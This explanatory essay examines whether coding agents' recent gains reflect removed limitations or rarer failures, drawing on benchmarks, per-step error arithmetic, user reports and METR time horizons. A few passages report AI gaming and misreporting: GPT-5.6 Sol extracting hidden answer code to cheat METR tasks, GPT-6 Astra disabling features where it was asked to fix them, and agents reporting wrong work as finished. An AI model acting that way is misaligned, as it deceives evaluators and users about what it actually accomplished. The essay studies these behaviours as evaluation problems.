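# Are coding models overcoming fundamental limits, or only failing less often?

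## What is the difference between removing a limitation and failing less often?

A large language model learns from huge amounts of text and code to continue whatever text it receives. A coding agent is such a model connected to tools that let it read and edit the files of a software project, run the result and react to what happens, over many steps. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two by feedback, since an agent uses what it observes to choose its next action, whereas a model on its own writes its code in one go and has no chance to revise it.

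Since 2024, programmers and commentators have said that each new generation of coding models has "finally got good". This can mean that the new model does something earlier models could not do at all. It can also mean that the model does the same things with fewer mistakes, in which case the remaining mistakes occur in longer and rarer jobs, where people take a while to encounter them. The difference affects how programmers check the model's work, because they will stop looking for a kind of bug they believe has become impossible but will keep checking for one they believe has become ten times rarer, at least on long jobs.

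### How benchmarks score an agent

Most published figures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic marking. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how SWE-bench, a widely copied benchmark released in 2023, works. Each task starts from a bug report or request that the maintainers of one of 12 open-source Python projects have already dealt with. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. When it has finished, the benchmark runs tests that failed on the old code and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass. The task counts as solved only if all of them pass.

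Newer benchmarks keep these hidden tests out of the agent's reach. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) holds them outside the agent's workspace, and the set-up in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) adds them only after the agent's process has ended and any edits to the files they belong in have been undone. The agent's own testing would be a poor substitute. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open model, at the first point where a test run by the agent passed. Even when the agent had run the right test file, 28% of its fixes failed the hidden tests.

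The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages what it can see of its earlier work and decides when a run ends. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* and *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) both stress that a score reflects the model and the harness together. Harnesses also change faster than models. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a harness update can fundamentally change an agent's behaviour while the model stays the same, so a user who thinks the model has improved may be seeing the effect of a new harness.

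A success rate is the share of attempts that pass. Benchmarks often run one attempt per task and report the average over all tasks, which hides how success rates differ between tasks. Repeated attempts reveal some of these differences. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt has a 75% chance of success, at least one of three attempts will succeed 98% of the time, but all three will succeed only 42% of the time.

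### Two readings of the same rise

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a new model could score higher than an older one on a benchmark, say 60% instead of 30%. Both definitions rely on the set of tasks that a model would solve at least once if it had unlimited attempts. *Capability expansion* means that the newer model's set contains a task that the older model's set lacks. *Efficiency improvement* means that the newer model succeeds more often per attempt on a task in both sets. The paper studies reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, but the definitions work for any pair of models.

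By this definition, one new task is enough for an expansion, so claims about fundamental limits should meet a somewhat higher bar. A limit has been removed if models can now solve a whole class of tasks or steps that they used to fail no matter how many times they tried. Models are only failing less often if they still make the same kinds of error, but rarely enough that the errors show up only on longer or rarer tasks.

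A benchmark score doesn't show whether a model has overcome a limitation or only fails less often. A model that always solves 30 of 100 tasks and never solves the other 70 scores 30%, and so does a model that solves every task 30% of the time. Suppose the first improves to always solving 60 tasks, and the second to solving every task 60% of the time, so that both score 60%. With ten attempts per task, the share of tasks solved at least once (pass@10) rises from 30% to 60% for the first model. For the second, it rises only from 97% to more than 99.9%, because the older version could already solve nearly every task, though not reliably.

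Some limits come from an agent's set-up rather than from the model. Zhai and colleagues give the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director, which takes two searches because the second needs the name that the first returns. An agent allowed only one search will fail however often it tries, unless it guesses correctly or has memorised the facts it needs. A harness that allows two searches removes the limit without changing the model. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR reported that the projects' maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing fixes that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a cleaned-up version of SWE-bench. METR declined to call this a fundamental limitation, because the agents had no opportunity to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer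 would.

### The arithmetic of long jobs

Failing less often can account for large improvements. Suppose that a job has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what came before, and that a single failed step spoils the job. The job then succeeds with probability p^n. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to derive the number of steps at which the success rate falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(p).

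| Success per step | Success on a 100-step job | Length completed half the time | Length completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps | 223 steps |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would be hard to notice in single steps, but it would raise the success rate on 100-step jobs from 37% to about 90%. The job length that the agent completes half the time would grow from 69 steps to 693. The calculation assumes no new kind of ability, and the agent would still fail most 1,000-step jobs. It would complete 37% of them, the same rate it had on 100-step jobs before the improvement.

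Sinha and colleagues offer the formula only as an illustration, and its assumptions are crude. Real steps differ in difficulty, and an agent that runs its own tests can go back and fix a mistake. But the formula explains why people easily mistake accumulated small errors for an inability. In one of their experiments, the models had a list of words with a number for each. They had only to look up one word's number each turn and add it to a running total, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had gone wrong in more than half of its runs within 15 turns, so a test that checked only the fiftieth total would have suggested that these models cannot add.

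### What would tell the readings apart

The most direct evidence that a newer model has overcome a limit is a task that it sometimes solves and the older model never does. If a limit is gone, there should be whole groups of such tasks, and the older model should keep failing them even with extra attempts. If the newer model only fails less often, the older one should be able to solve most of the tasks that seemed beyond it, given enough attempts.

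In practice, saying that a model "never" completes a task means that it failed in every attempt that was run. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 100-step job about once in 38,000 attempts, so 64 attempts would almost certainly all fail. A successor that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job more than a third of the time. This improvement looks exactly like the removal of a limitation, and only testing the steps separately can show that the model is just failing less often at each one.

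A model can also fail a task repeatedly because the task is faulty. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests import a function by a name that isn't in the task description, so many correct fixes fail. Anthropic advises that when a current model scores zero over many attempts, the task is usually broken. A sudden success can also be misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the material had been in the model's training data. The model's written reasoning for one of these tasks included a detail from the project's later release notes.

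Running the same task repeatedly can help distinguish the two, even when the older model occasionally succeeds. If a limitation has been removed, the older model fails every time and the newer one succeeds nearly every time. If the newer model only fails less often, both models have mixed results, with more successes for the newer one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure agreement between runs of a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average this over tasks. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, while one that solves every task 60% of the time scores 0.04, although their success rates are the same.

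Retries can also show whether a score fell because models hit a limit or because they failed more often. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, gave 16 models errands in simulated everyday apps, first in a clean environment and then with complications such as a contact who contradicts the user's instructions. The average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Of the 13 models that got four attempts, 12 did worse with the best of four under complications than with a single clean attempt. GPT-5.6 sol, for example, scored 44% with the best of four under complications and 93% with a single clean attempt. Bad luck alone would not produce such a gap. It looks more like a limit that the complications expose, although four attempts are too few to show that a model could never succeed.

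The shape of a plot of success against task length is another clue, more than its position. If every stretch of a task is equally risky and failures become rarer across the board, the curve stretches to the right but keeps its shape. In the table above, the 50% length and the 80% length both grow about tenfold between the second row and the third. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) explains this using the hazard rate, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. When that rate is constant, dividing it by some factor multiplies the task length at every success rate by the same factor. When the rate rises or falls during a task, the lengths at different success rates can grow by different factors, so a slight change of shape is weak evidence by itself that a limit has been removed. Still, removing a limit should normally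 change the curve's shape. If three in ten long tasks contain a step that the model cannot do, its success on long tasks cannot exceed 70%, however rarely it fails at other steps, and that ceiling rises only when the model can do the step.

Removing a limitation should nearly eliminate one kind of error and leave the others about as common as before, whereas failing less often in general should reduce every kind by roughly the same proportion. This comparison only works if the older and newer models are given the same tasks, because people give better models harder work, which produces its own kinds of errors.

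Recovery from mistakes is probably the hardest of these signs to judge from outside. If a limitation has been removed, a model that used to carry a mistake through to the end now notices and repairs it. If the model is only failing less often, it makes fewer mistakes, but each one still ruins the job. Both changes can produce the same completion rate. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of steps and repairs nine in ten of them has an effective failure rate of 0.1% per step, so it completes about 90% of 100-step jobs. An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and repairs none completes the same share. Only the record of the run distinguishes them.

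### Whether there is a sharp line at all

Some people reject the distinction between removing a limitation and failing less often. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, two models from late 2025, as a case where incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and models can suddenly solve many harder coding problems. On this view, a large enough fall in the error rate is a new ability, and a "fundamental" limit is one that models have not yet overcome.

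The same arithmetic was central to an older dispute about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that much of the suddenness came from how answers were scored. A sum with a five-digit answer counts as right only if every digit is right, so the chance of success is again p^n, with digits in place of steps. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits instead, performance improved smoothly as models grew, and with more test questions they found that even small models got some whole answers right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows the effect in its simplest form, where applying a pass mark to a steadily rising score produces a sudden jump.

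That explanation does not cover everything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, reports that sharp transitions also appear in continuous measures and in models' internal representations during training. Even where the explanation holds, it may matter less to users than to scientists, because software often has to be right in every part, which makes all-or-nothing marking appropriate. On the threshold view, the point at which a limitation counts as removed depends on how much failure the user can tolerate. A team that will hand over 100-step jobs once nine in ten succeed sees a breakthrough when the model's success rate per step reaches 99.9%. A team that can tolerate only one bad job in a thousand needs about 99.999% per step, so the same model is not yet reliable enough for its work.

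A model can also overcome a limitation and fail less often at the same time, or improve in one of these ways while getting worse in the other. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and image problems. The trained models solved more problems with a single attempt at each, but the original models solved more with tens or hundreds of attempts. Training had therefore raised the success rate while narrowing the range of problems the models could solve. Yue and colleagues concede that even random text would hit on a solution given astronomically many attempts, but the original models pulled ahead within a practical number.

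Zhai and colleagues found the reverse for questions that need one search to build on another. Out of 100 such questions, their trained agent solved five that the untrained agent missed in all 64 attempts, and missed one that the untrained agent solved. With a single attempt per question, the two were nearly level. On 100 mathematics problems, which the training had left out, each agent solved three that the other never did, so gaining five questions and losing one is weak evidence that training expanded what the agent can solve.

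## Why do people keep saying that coding models have "finally got good"?

People who say that coding models have finally got good are describing their own work, usually over a few days or weeks. Hardly any of them have run a model 64 times on the same question. Their reports are still useful, because programmers give agents jobs that no benchmark contains and notice how often they have to step in. But people have said much the same thing about several successive generations of models.

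### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5

Every is a newsletter company whose staff build software with the models they review. In November 2025, its reviewers wrote in *Vibe Check* (2025) that no coding model had made them as enthusiastic as Claude Opus 4.5 since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Kieran Klaassen, who runs one of the company's products, listed 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4 among the releases "you always remember".

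People remember the next releases less fondly. In early 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 together with Claude Code, a harness that programmers run from the command line. In an interview on Willison's blog, Anthropic's Cat Wu recalled having to monitor "every single little thing it tried to do" and frequently refusing it permission to go on. LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who was amazed around May 2025 that some prompts produced working code at the first attempt. Claude Opus 4 came out at about that time. Solmaz's *What did @karpathy see / was shown?* (2026) calls it "a glimpse into the future" and then describes a whole summer of swearing at it.

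Not everyone reported jumps. In September 2025, AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress* that coding was perhaps the only use of AI where he had felt "slow, gradual improvement". A month later Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, said of AI agents in general, "They just don't work." According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, his complaints included that agents lacked a functioning memory and were unreliable on complex computer tasks.

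Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, and OpenAI followed with GPT-5.2 in December. Every's reviewers had found that earlier models could build a simple first version of an app, but the code became contradictory and full of bugs if they kept asking for more. They had "not found that limit yet" with Opus 4.5. One of the reviewers, Klaassen, ran 11 projects in about six hours, and none went off course.

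Simon Willison, who had the same model over the same weekend, was not confident that his work had exposed a meaningful difference between it and the older Sonnet 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (2025) describes two days in which Opus did most of the work on a new version of one of his open-source tools, across 39 files. When his preview access ran out with the job unfinished, he went back to Sonnet 4.5 and carried on at the same pace. Six weeks later he wrote the remark about an invisible capability line. The programmer Martin Alderson also changed his mind. In *Are we in a GPT-4-style leap that evals can't see?*, he at first noticed "absolutely no difference" between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, but later found that Opus could work for an hour or more without correction.

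### The winter wave

Most of the well-known claims date from January to March 2026. Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, called the two months of releases a tipping point. Karpathy said that he wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November and left 20% to agents, and that the proportions reversed in December. On 26 February, in a post that Willison quoted, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He had seen an agent build a dashboard for analysing video in 30 minutes from a plain English request. According to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he thought the same job would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

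Willison gathered more of these accounts on his blog. Paul Ford, a writer and former software executive, was finishing side projects that had sat in folders for a decade. Chris Ashworth, who makes software for theatres and had thought AI coding tools were "garbage" whenever he checked, built a lighting design application in a few days for three people to use. Max Woolf, another sceptic, gave the models jobs that would have taken him months, and they kept doing them correctly. By May the software author Martin Fowler had named the episode, and his *November Inflection* (2026) describes Opus 4.5 combined with Claude Code as its key moment.

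The measured gain was much smaller than the one people felt. According to Anthropic's figures in *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Opus 4.5 at high effort beat Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. Sonnet 4.5 had scored about 77%, so Opus 4.5 failed roughly a fifth fewer tasks. The benchmark's faulty tasks probably hide part of the improvement, since no model can fairly solve them. Even so, the gain doesn't look like a change from agents that don't work to agents that do.

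Other programmers felt a smaller change, or none. Some saw almost no progress since the previous August, even after following all the popular advice. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4* describes two stages of improvement, one in summer 2025 and one around the new year. Over those two stages, AI's share of the author's coding effort rose from about 20% to about 60%.

Karpathy was enthusiastic, but he said the errors had changed from simple syntax mistakes to the "subtle conceptual errors" of a hasty junior developer. Models still made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they could write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. He advised anyone whose code mattered to watch them "like a hawk". So people can say that agents "basically work" while still expecting them to make mistakes.

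### The claims of summer and autumn 2026

By late May 2026 some of the excitement had worn off. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, the developer Manton Reece (2026) wrote that small improvements were hard to notice "when you're already at really good". He expected the next big advance to be a new app rather than a new model.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 about two weeks later, and people again made claims like those from November. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities* collects first reactions from the three days before a US government order took the model offline. In it, Karpathy calls Fable a step change of the same order as the one in November. He had joined Anthropic by then, as Solmaz pointed out, but had not when he made his earlier claims. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called Fable the biggest step since Opus 4.5. He was struck that it took measurements,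 added logs and confirmed that a bug was gone before reporting it fixed.

One user described Fable as "Opus but doesn't make mistakes". Another, Patrick Stevens, agreed that it was visibly better at coding than Opus but said that GPT-5.5 "still routinely finds critical bugs in its work". Both users could be accurately describing what they saw, because someone who doesn't have a second model review the code may not notice its bugs.

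The more specific reports are harder to dismiss. Osmani, who called Fable "a step change", reported that it fixed a bug in video-call software that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had both missed. The programmer known as Taelin had Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 spend eight hours trying to speed up an experimental program, and Opus sped up most tests by between 6% and 34%. In two hours Fable made one test more than 17 times faster by finding a source of waste that Taelin had overlooked, though Taelin had not yet checked that the optimisation was correct. Fable also found a serious bug that Taelin hadn't asked about.

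Every's *Vibe Check* of Fable 5 gave it 91 out of 100 on the company's own test of senior engineering work, against 63 for Opus 4.8, but Every's less experienced testers struggled to find a use for it. In July, Silas Alberti of Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, said in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) that Fable was the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. The piece is marketing, but the claim is specific. The following month, Willison quoted the developer Drew Breunig, who found Fable "incredible" but too expensive, since Opus was good enough for most of the code Breunig's team needed.

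Two more releases drew similar claims in September. OpenAI introduced *GPT-6 Astra* as the best model for software engineering to date, and Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, said it was "finally time" to exploit models of its class. Willison reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis had scored Astra the same as its predecessor overall and two points higher on coding. In Every's *Fable 5.1 Vibe Check*, the reviewers asked whether Fable 5.1 was another "4.5 moment". They reported that it could run for days and handle coding problems that Fable 5 could not. They had called Fable 5 a "warp drive" in June, but now described it as slow and hard to understand. Klaassen objected in the same review that "Fable never sucked".

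Most of these people did not take back their earlier claims. Every's reviewers had already called Fable 5 slow in June, so in September they changed their emphasis more than their verdict. Karpathy didn't withdraw his February claim when he praised Fable, and Solmaz's praise for Opus 4 appears alongside the complaint about it. Expectations changed instead; by the end of 2025, Steinberger expected the working code that had amazed him in May.

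People also keep praising much the same things, but they now leave agents alone for longer. Alderson and Ford were impressed by an hour of unattended work in the winter, Alberti by a night in July, and Every's reviewers by several days in September. Running time is a poor measure of difficulty, because a slower model takes longer to do the same job. But we would expect to hear about increasingly long runs if failures were becoming rarer or agents were getting better at repairing them.

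### How steady gains can feel sudden

A programmer with a job to do has to decide whether to give it to an agent, and that decision has a threshold. Suppose that the job takes time T by hand and that checking the agent's attempt takes c. If the attempt is wrong, the programmer spends r cleaning up and then does the job by hand after all. With a chance p that the agent succeeds, delegating costs c + (1 − p)(T + r) on average. This is less than T when

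p > (c + r) / (T + r).

If checking takes a quarter of the time the job would take by hand, and cleaning up takes half, the threshold is 0.75 / 1.5, or 50%. The table applies this threshold to a job of 100 steps, using the earlier simplification that the steps are independent and all of them must succeed. The error rate per step halves from one row to the next.

| Success per step | Success on the whole job | Average cost of delegating |
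|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 1.55T |
| 99% | 37% | 1.20T |
| 99.5% | 61% | 0.84T |
| 99.75% | 78% | 0.58T |
| 99.875% | 88% | 0.43T |

Delegating to the first model wastes a lot of time. The second model makes half as many mistakes, but delegating to it still takes 20% longer than doing the work by hand, so a sensible programmer tries it and gives up. The third halves the mistakes again, and delegating to it takes 16% less time than working by hand. That programmer could honestly say that agents didn't work before and work now, although the second halving was no more remarkable than the first. Later halvings save less and less, about 0.26T and then 0.16T, which may be why Reece found new releases hard to tell apart.

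The threshold can also turn a small improvement into a large change of habit. If delegating a job is worthwhile when the model has at least a 50% chance of completing it, a model that succeeds at 99% of steps is worth using on jobs of up to 69 steps, and one that succeeds at 99.5% on jobs of up to 138. A programmer whose jobs mostly fall between those lengths would go from delegating a little to delegating nearly everything. Karpathy's switch from 20% to 80% could have happened this way. Those percentages reflect which jobs he thought worth delegating, and the model's success rate may have risen much less.

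Thresholds differ between kinds of work, so different people see the jump at different releases. If checking takes half of T and cleaning up after a failure takes twice T, as it might for code that handles payments, the agent has to succeed 83% of the time. On a 100-step job, that requires about 99.8% success per step. The threshold is lower for projects that nobody would have done by hand. Ashworth would never have spent weeks on an app for three users, so the comparison with T hardly matters to him. If he loses nothing by throwing away a failed attempt, delegating is worthwhile as soon as p times the value of the app exceeds the value of the time spent checking. Karpathy likewise said that the main effect for him was doing more things rather than doing the same things faster.

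In October 2026, Willison discussed a team of game developers who let agents work with very little supervision. They said Fable 5 was the first model to make this possible, and that the later Opus 5.5 didn't quite manage it. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to apply fixes from a security review, it turned off the insecure features instead of fixing them. A game has a low r in the formula, and Willison had trouble imagining the same way of working for software where mistakes have more serious consequences.

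The formula leaves out at least one important factor, the failures that checking doesn't catch. Agents sometimes produce a silent miss, which is wrong work that they report as finished. A user who overlooks these misses will overestimate p and may start delegating too early, with just as strong a sense of a breakthrough.

### The older dispute about apparent jumps

The same effect came up in the dispute over emergent abilities, where Schaeffer and colleagues attributed apparent jumps in ability to all-or-nothing marking. They assumed that a model's average error in predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) falls smoothly as the model gets larger, so its chance of getting each token right rises smoothly too. For a five-digit answer, raising the success rate per digit from 50% to 80% and then to 95% raises the all-or-nothing score from 3% to 33% and then to 77%, while the average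 number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1 and then to 0.25.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored GPT-3 models' answers to two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. It also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests on which other researchers had catalogued sudden abilities. More than 92% of those cases were scored by either exact match with the right answer or multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. The paper also produced sudden jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any, by applying strict pass marks.

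Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper that defined emergent abilities, accepted that marking explains some cases but denied that this made them unimportant. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he argued that a user who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that giving partial credit for 37 does not help measure whether a model can add. He also pointed out that nobody had shown how to use the smooth scores to predict when the all-or-nothing score would rise. The computer scientist Tianshi Li likewise told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the abilities were "still unpredictable" in that sense.

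Some jumps also remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked how models performed on two multiple-choice exams over the course of training, measuring both the number of correct answers and the probability the models gave to the right answer. Both measures stayed flat until the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level, and then improved. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall short of the formula's cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump.

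Wei's point about users seems right for coding agents, since the person who gave up on agents at 37% and returned at 61% was responding to a real difference. The model need not have changed as suddenly to produce that difference, but a sudden change can't be ruled out, because some jumps remain under less strict scoring.

### Harnesses, holidays and harder tasks

Several other things changed along with the models in the winter of 2025. Anthropic improved Claude Code's planning feature on the day it released Opus 4.5. It also cut the price of its Opus models to a third, which left Opus 4.5 costing about 1.7 times as much per token as Sonnet, down from five times. Many people who noticed a jump may therefore have been comparing a cheaper model with Opus, which they had rarely used before. Five days before Opus 4.5, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which it had trained to continue a job after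 condensing the record of its earlier work. OpenAI said this let the model finish jobs that would previously have failed because the record was too long for it to take in at once. That is a better candidate for a removed limit than most of what people praised that winter, although Claude Code could already summarise earlier work when space ran out.

Lambert had found that the software around a model, its harness, could matter a lot. In September 2025 he compared three harnesses that could all run the same Claude model. He found Claude Code far better than Cursor, and Cursor far better than GitHub Copilot, which seemed to him "borderline drunk at the wheel". He had also tried OpenAI's new coding model with an outdated Codex harness, and saw an "immediate massive jump in performance" when he updated it. A better harness can lower the delegation threshold as well as raise the success rate. If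 automatic tests cut checking to a tenth of T and easier repairs cut cleanup to a quarter of T, the threshold falls from 50% to 28%. The agent that completes 37% of its jobs then becomes worth using, even though the model hasn't changed.

Timing helps to explain why so many people noticed at the same time. A programmer who last tried an agent in August and tried again over Christmas would see several months of improvement at once. Fowler observed that the Christmas break gave usually busy people a couple of weeks to try the new models. Willison made the same point to LeadDev, but thought the models had also improved, and credited reinforcement learning on code, where a computer can easily check the answers. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb added that people had learned to use the models better and that the tools around the models had improved.

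People also change what they ask for. Willison used to keep a collection of tasks just beyond the best models, but they had "fallen one-by-one" until he had too few left to tell new models apart. Once models can do the old jobs, ambitious users try harder ones, run into new failures, and can be impressed again when the next model handles them. Anthropic encouraged this with Fable, advising developers to start with something harder than they would expect earlier versions to manage. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but it also means that users try the new model on jobs they never gave the old one.

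### What a user's report of a jump can show

A careful report from one user can show that delegating became worthwhile for that person's jobs with a particular harness, and it can suggest tasks for researchers to test. It usually can't show how much the success rate rose, or whether the model, the harness or the user was responsible. It also doesn't establish a gain in productivity, since people can be delighted with a tool that saves them little time.

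Willison asked AI companies to publish prompts that failed on the previous model and succeed on the new one. Such examples would be more informative than a gain of a few points on a benchmark, but one attempt with each model isn't enough to show that the old model couldn't do the task. If two older models each fix a certain kind of bug 30% of the time, both will miss it on the first try in 49% of cases. If a newer model fixes such bugs 60% of the time, stories like Osmani's will be common even though the older models could have fixed all of those bugs with a few more attempts. Testing the new model only on tasks the old one failed makes the comparison more misleading. A model that solves each of 100 tasks 30% of the time will fail about 70 on the first attempt, and running the same model again on those 70 would solve about 21.

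Reports of many failed attempts are stronger evidence. Zachariah Schwab, one of the users quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Capabilities*, had asked ChatGPT to review a piece of low-level code at least 15 times. Fable then suggested two changes that looked stupid to Schwab but cut the code's processor cycles by 20%. If each ChatGPT review had an 18% chance of finding those changes, 15 reviews in a row would miss them only about one time in 20. With a 5% chance, all 15 would miss them nearly half the time. The story is therefore good evidence that the older models rarely found the changes, but only weak evidence that they never could.

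Reports that nothing has changed have the opposite weakness. Willison kept up his pace after returning to Sonnet 4.5, but both models may have been able to do the remaining work on his project nearly every time, which would hide even a large improvement. To detect a change, he would have needed tasks that the older model often failed, and he said he had almost run out of those.

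## What does the growing length of completed tasks show?

METR gives every model the same tasks, whereas programmers try new models on their own work. It expresses the result as a time horizon, the length of task that an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by the time a skilled person would need, not the agent's running time. At a 50% success rate, the best models' time horizon rose from under four minutes in early 2023 to about 12 hours in early 2026.

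### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The suite METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, which would take a person between a second and about 30 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. It uses the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks have no usable timings, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for those.

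METR bases its task lengths on the times of people who have never seen the project before. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours, and someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

Each agent attempts each task about six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

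Here t is the time a task takes a human, p(t) is the agent's chance of completing it, and METR fits h and β to each model's results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p(t) to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.6, it is about a tenth.

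An agent with a two-hour horizon may pass some two-hour tasks every time and others never, so it doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each one. A longer horizon also doesn't show by itself whether a model has overcome a limit or only fails less often.

### From four minutes to a working week

The table lists some of METR's 50% horizons. METR published the first five estimates in January 2026, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, gave the last figure in March. To get the intervals, METR repeats the calculation many times on random selections of its tasks and runs, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

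| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

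METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months for models released from 2019 to early 2025. In January it changed many of its tasks, and the new suite gives a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023. The change lowered the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the faster pace is partly a result of which tasks METR chose.

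The trend is still much more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Individual horizons changed much more, and counting people's failed attempts as well as their successes raised them by 28% to 47%.

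By the time of Opus 4.6, METR was running out of hard tasks. In January, Cotra had predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra thought this far too low, as *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) explains. But Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of them are guesses. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or longer. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

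Cheating made the next measurement unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating runs as failures, about 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust.

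On 20 November, METR published new results from a suite with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. So the growth continued past the old suite's ceiling.

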